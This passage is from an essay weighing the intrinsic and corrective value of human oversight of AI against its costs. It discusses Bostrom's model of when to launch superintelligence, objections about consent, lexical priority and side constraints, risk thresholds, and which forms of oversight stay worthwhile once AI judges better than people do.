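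Treating v as a property of the whole system creates a problem when decisions are assessed one at a time. Suppose the city hands over its ten departments one by one, and residents stop governing themselves at some point along the way. Anyone who assesses a single handover will find that residents still run most things, conclude that v is close to zero and approve it. They will approve the next one for the same reason. If the city plans all ten in advance and thinks each is equally likely to be the one that ends self-government, each has an expected loss of 5,000 units a year. That amount is small enough to overlook, but overlooking it in all ten assessments omits the full loss of 50,000 units a year.

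### Counting correction value twice

The formula gives the wrong answer if v already includes some of the overseer's usefulness. Suppose a resident says she would give up 2 units per decision to keep a human check, but 1.5 of those units reflect her belief that people catch the AI's mistakes. Only the other 0.5 is intrinsic value. Adding it to the correction value of −0.59 gives −0.09, so she should drop the check even if it's free. Using her full 2 units would give 1.41 and wrongly favor keeping it.

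Double counting is a serious danger with measured exchange rates, because respondents who want a human involved may just distrust the algorithm. It can also happen in policy arguments that don't rely on a survey. The power to withdraw an AI is partly a way to limit losses from a bad one, and in the two-period example that protection is already worth 5d − 9g. Someone who includes that value and then adds a premium for control because "we might need to switch it off" counts the same benefit twice.

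The fixed-outcomes test shows how to avoid this. People should first put every effect of the check into the correction term, including effects on later safety and on how people feel. Then they can ask how much more they would give up for the check if all those effects were the same without it. Only that amount is v, and it may be much smaller than people expected. A small v would be a problem for some defences of human oversight, but it wouldn't justify adding those effects to v.

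### Bostrom's case for an early launch

The largest decision of this kind is whether and when to build superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will eventually die, but a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure nearly everything that kills people. He considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

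In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average. After a successful launch, they would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today and so live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching now would kill everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

The general version also covers how good life is. Let m0 be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m1 the rate after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of life in each case. At a constant death rate m, a person can expect 1/m more years, so life without the launch is worth q0/m0. Launching is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching is therefore better if

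x < 1 − q0·m1/(q1·m0)

If life became both longer and twice as good, the threshold would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. If a launch added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the threshold would be 33%.

Bostrom says his simple model shows only when a launch would increase life expectancy, and he doesn't claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. In his later models, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months, or 2.6 years if people also discount the future at 3% a year. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years, because researchers learn fastest once they have the actual system to test.

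Human control does have a role in that plan. In one version, people run tests during the pause and launch only when the results look good enough. Bostrom says the value of the tests depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on them. But this is correction value, because in the model the power to say no has value only because people may use it to avoid a disaster.

Bostrom's formula also assigns no value to people keeping power after the launch. It counts the survivors' 1,400 years at full quality even if they never make another collective decision. Bostrom defines the risk in the formula as the risk of human extinction, and says the tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence is "plausibly as high as 100%", since a misaligned AI might not kill everyone. This follows only if surviving under such an AI counts the same as surviving under one that does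 what people want.

He doesn't assign a value to human control anywhere else in the paper. He mentions weaker democratic oversight, concentrated power and totalitarianism, but only as possible effects of a badly designed pause. He lists loss of autonomy among the reasons people find extra years in old age less appealing, so he apparently accepts that autonomy affects how good a life is, but he doesn't apply this to life under a superintelligence.

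The same gap appears in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), which defines an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. This definition would not cover a future in which people are healthy and comfortable but have no say in what happens to them.

### Entering the loss as a lower quality of life

One way to fill the gap is to treat the loss of self-government as a lower quality of life after launch. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) offers some support by treating human oversight as part of well-being, through people's capacity to reflect and make decisions based on their values. It doesn't say how much well-being people would lose without oversight. The thresholds below use Bostrom's formula, but he doesn't calculate them, and the quality values under 1 are only illustrations.

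| Quality of life after launch, compared with now | 1,400 years expected | 1,400 years expected, discounted at 3% a year | 60 years expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 44% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 30% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 94% | Never launch | Never launch |
| 0.1 | 71% | Never launch | Never launch |

With 1,400 undiscounted years, losing self-government hardly matters. Even if it made life only a tenth as good, those years would be worth 140 years of life as it is now, still far more than 40. With 60 years, the threshold falls to zero if life is two-thirds as good as it is now. If life is any worse than that, people shouldn't launch even a system that is certain not to kill them.

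The middle column is less familiar but probably more important. At Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3%, 40 years are worth 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 years are worth 33. The threshold then reaches zero when quality falls to about 0.56. So the claim that longer lives would easily make up for lost self-government depends on valuing a year in the distant future almost as much as next year.

The simple model also obscures much of the loss because it has only two options, launching now and never launching. Suppose people could wait and then launch in a way that kept them in control. Assume that the risk of extinction stays at 20% however long they wait, that there is no discounting, and that quality is halved if they launch now and lose control. On Bostrom's figures for death rates, it would be worth waiting up to 29 years. If losing control reduced quality only to 0.8, it would be worth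 waiting about nine years.

So a loss that barely changes whether to launch can greatly affect when and how to launch. The harm of waiting is also much easier to see in this version. Over 29 years at those death rates, about half the people alive today would die before the launch. Most of them would be old or ill, and Bostrom points out that such people have the strongest interest in launching early. They would bear the harm of waiting, while other people would enjoy the self-government gained by it.

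Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder with a different aim, the survival of humanity as a whole. Each year of waiting makes AI safer but exposes humanity to other dangers, such as nuclear war. In this model, the best time to launch AI is when the yearly proportional improvement in the chance of success has fallen to the yearly risk from those other dangers. If that risk is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk is just under 1%.

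Now suppose that people count losing control as a failure too, and that they have a 30% chance of surviving the launch but losing control. If that chance is the same whenever they launch, it reduces the probability of success by the same proportion at every date and leaves the best date unchanged. But if another year of work on keeping AI revocable would cut the chance of losing control from 30% to 29%, the chance of success rises by 1.4%, which is 14 times the background risk of waiting. In this model, the danger of losing control is a reason to wait only if people use the time to reduce it.

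### Who decides on the surgery

Even if self-government counts as part of quality of life, someone else can still do the calculation for the people affected. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objects that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own preferences and lets a utilitarian planner decide whether and when to operate. People may want their children to have happy lives, for example, or want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that the patient would presumably have the final say, and that anyone can analyse the tradeoffs to inform a choice without taking a position on who should make it. He adds that AI could help people understand their world better than they do now.

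In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom similarly complains that the paper counts people's well-being but largely ignores their preferences and consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would go too far, since it would amount to a ban, but he wants consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom is right that people can compare the consequences of a launch without first deciding who should choose it. But if people value deciding for its own sake, a launch they chose is better than an identical one imposed on them. A full comparison would have to include that difference, so it can't be entirely neutral about who decides. Haggstrom's majority would help here.

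Another commenter in the same discussion points to an outcome missing from the model, in which powerful people align AI to themselves and hold everyone else in "inescapable servitude". Others doubted that this would happen, partly because the powerful would have no economic use for human servants. The formula requires quality of life to be positive, so it cannot represent servitude that is worse than death, as some forms might be. In those cases, longer lives would make the outcome worse.

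### Refusing to set a price

The discussion so far assumes that some finite benefit could make up for a loss of human control. Many people think this is a mistake, and philosophers and psychologists have described several ways someone might reject such a tradeoff.

Lexical priority is the most demanding option. Someone who gives human control lexical priority considers other benefits only when two policies are exactly equal in control, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters are the same. John Rawls gives basic liberties this kind of priority over economic gains, at least in reasonably favourable conditions.

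A side constraint limits what people may do instead of ranking outcomes. Robert Nozick introduced the idea to distinguish respecting rights from trying to minimise violations of them. Someone who wants to protect self-government might seize power in one city to stop coups in two others. A constraint against seizing power forbids this, even though more cities would govern themselves as a result. People can usually waive a constraint that protects them, as a patient does by agreeing to surgery. A developer who may not impose an uncontrollable AI on people might therefore be allowed to launch one with their consent.

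*Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) comes close to a side constraint on AI. It argues from human dignity that people should keep the final say, or at least the power to review decisions, in areas such as credit, healthcare, employment and criminal justice. It also calls for ethical safeguards to be binding requirements in the design of these systems. This very broad constraint would require a hospital to accept worse results in every case the overseer reviewed in a field where her correction value is −0.59, however little the patients cared who made the decision.

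A third possibility is that control and other goods can't be ranked against each other. Raz's test for this is to improve one option slightly. Suppose a city can't say whether it is better to run its own hospitals or to hand them to an AI that would save 300 more lives a year. If the options were equally good, saving 301 lives would make the AI better. If the city still can't say, neither option was better and they weren't equal either. Raz calls such options incommensurable. Ruth Chang thinks some of them are comparable and calls these "on a par", just as two very different artists can be comparable in greatness without being exactly equal.

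Raz also thinks that refusing to trade can be part of valuing something. Someone who would sell a friendship for enough money doesn't understand what friendship is. Laws against selling votes may express a similar attitude to self-government, though they also protect elections from rich buyers.

The formula is still useful when values are incomparable. Letting v be a range, say from 0.3 to 3, instead of a single number roughly represents the incomparability. People should keep the check if the loss from keeping it is 0.2 per action, and drop it if the loss is 5. A loss of 1.09 falls within the range, so the formula doesn't settle the choice. That is a good reason to let those who will live with the result decide, and to prefer an option they can reverse.

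Psychologists have studied people who refuse such trades. Philip Tetlock calls the values they won't trade "sacred", while Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca call them "protected". In one of Tetlock's experiments, people read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life or on other hospital needs. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy, but they thought better of him for taking his time when he had to choose between two sick boys.

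Tetlock distinguishes "taboo" trades, which exchange a sacred value for an ordinary one, from "tragic" trades between two sacred values. Someone who is outraged by selling democratic control for cheaper public services may still be willing to discuss giving some of it up to save lives. Bostrom's question is about a tragic trade, so people's refusal to put a price on control in pounds is weak evidence of how they would answer it.

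### Tiny risks and implied prices

The standard objection to lexical priority is that even the smallest risk to human control would outweigh any benefit. If an AI could save a million lives by designing a vaccine, but with a one-in-a-billion chance of slightly weakening human oversight, someone who gave oversight strict priority would have to refuse the vaccine. Almost every policy changes that risk at least slightly, so lives, health and money, which would matter only as tiebreakers, would almost never affect a decision. I doubt that anyone holds this view once they see what it implies. Side constraints have a similar problem, because a rule against taking away people's control leaves open how much *risk* of doing so is allowed.

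The usual reply is to add a threshold. A policy might be ruled out only if it has more than a one-in-10,000 chance of ending self-government, or the ban might be lifted when the benefits are large enough. Nozick left open whether constraints hold when respecting them would lead to catastrophe. A threshold resolves the vaccine case, but the figure will always look somewhat arbitrary. A threshold can also fail when people apply it to each policy separately. A hundred policies with a one-in-20,000 chance each would all pass, but their combined risk would be about 0.5%, which is 50 times the limit.

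Limiting the total risk, the obvious fix, still requires people to decide how much benefit justifies a given amount of risk, even if they never state it. Every policy that uses some of the allowance leaves less for others, so people have to ask which policies deliver the most benefit for the risk they use.

Economists often make the more general claim that every policy implicitly puts a value on what it trades off, even if the people who choose it refuse to set one and so don't know what it is. If a government turns down an AI that would save 500 lives a year because it wants to keep control, it has treated control as worth at least 500 lives a year. If it would accept an AI that saved 1,000, it values control at somewhere between 500 and 1,000 lives a year.

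This describes the choices correctly, but it proves less than it seems to. A person who gives up £100 to keep a promise doesn't necessarily value the promise at more than £100, because she may have thought the money was irrelevant. And if two options are incomparable, choosing one doesn't show that the chooser considered it better.

Still, comparing how many lives a government gives up to keep control in different cases can reveal waste. Suppose it keeps control of one region's hospitals, although handing them over to AI would save 800 lives a year, and hands over a similar region's hospitals to save 10. The reverse would have kept just as much control and saved 790 more people a year. Someone who thinks the value of control can't be measured in lives should object to this as strongly as an economist would.

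The most defensible position is probably to adopt one narrow constraint and allow tradeoffs on everything else. The constraint would forbid anyone to impose, without consent, an AI whose authority people couldn't later withdraw, and it would apply above some stated level of total risk. Whether a person approves each scan or permit would be an ordinary tradeoff between v and the harm from worse decisions. This position still requires an awkward choice of threshold, and a threat of extinction might still override the constraint. But it rules out tradeoffs only where people couldn't undo the loss, and keeping the constraint doesn't require giving up an AI's better judgment about scans.

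### Which forms of oversight remain worth having

Engineers already match the form of oversight to the stakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds "over the loop" to the familiar terms for oversight, meaning that people set a system's objectives and review its overall performance. It notes that having a person approve each decision gives the strongest control but is slow, and becomes rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. Over-the-loop oversight can handle far more cases, but people discover harm to individuals late. The paper recommends combining the two, with a person approving only decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

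That arrangement makes sense while people can improve the decisions they review. Once an AI judges better than they do, instrumental and intrinsic value are reasons for different forms of oversight, and the forms with the most intrinsic value mostly don't have a person review every case. The table is based on the assumption that people still need independent evidence about what the AI is doing.

| Form of oversight | Correction value once AI judgment is better | Intrinsic value once AI judgment is better |
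|---|---|---|
| An official approves each decision | Usually negative. Positive if a rare error would be disastrous and the official can spot it | Low in most cases, because the official is deciding for somebody else. Higher for choices between a community's values |
| A person monitors the system and steps in | Small, and falls as errors become rarer and attention drifts. Positive for obvious faults | Low, for the same reason |
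| Auditors check a sample afterwards | Positive if it warns people of a decline. Comes too late for the cases in the sample | Low in itself, but people need the evidence to contest or withdraw the AI's authority |
| The affected person chooses or refuses | Falls as the AI gets better at predicting what she wants | High for a career or a home, low for a drug dose |
| The affected person can appeal | Positive if appeals overturn mostly wrong decisions | Moderate, because she can demand reasons and challenge the result |
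| Citizens set the goals and limits | Positive while the AI still has to learn what people want | High, because this is a large part of governing themselves |
| Citizens can withdraw the AI's authority | Positive if they detect bad systems often enough to make up for wrongly withdrawing good ones | High, because without this power they would depend on the AI's goodwill |
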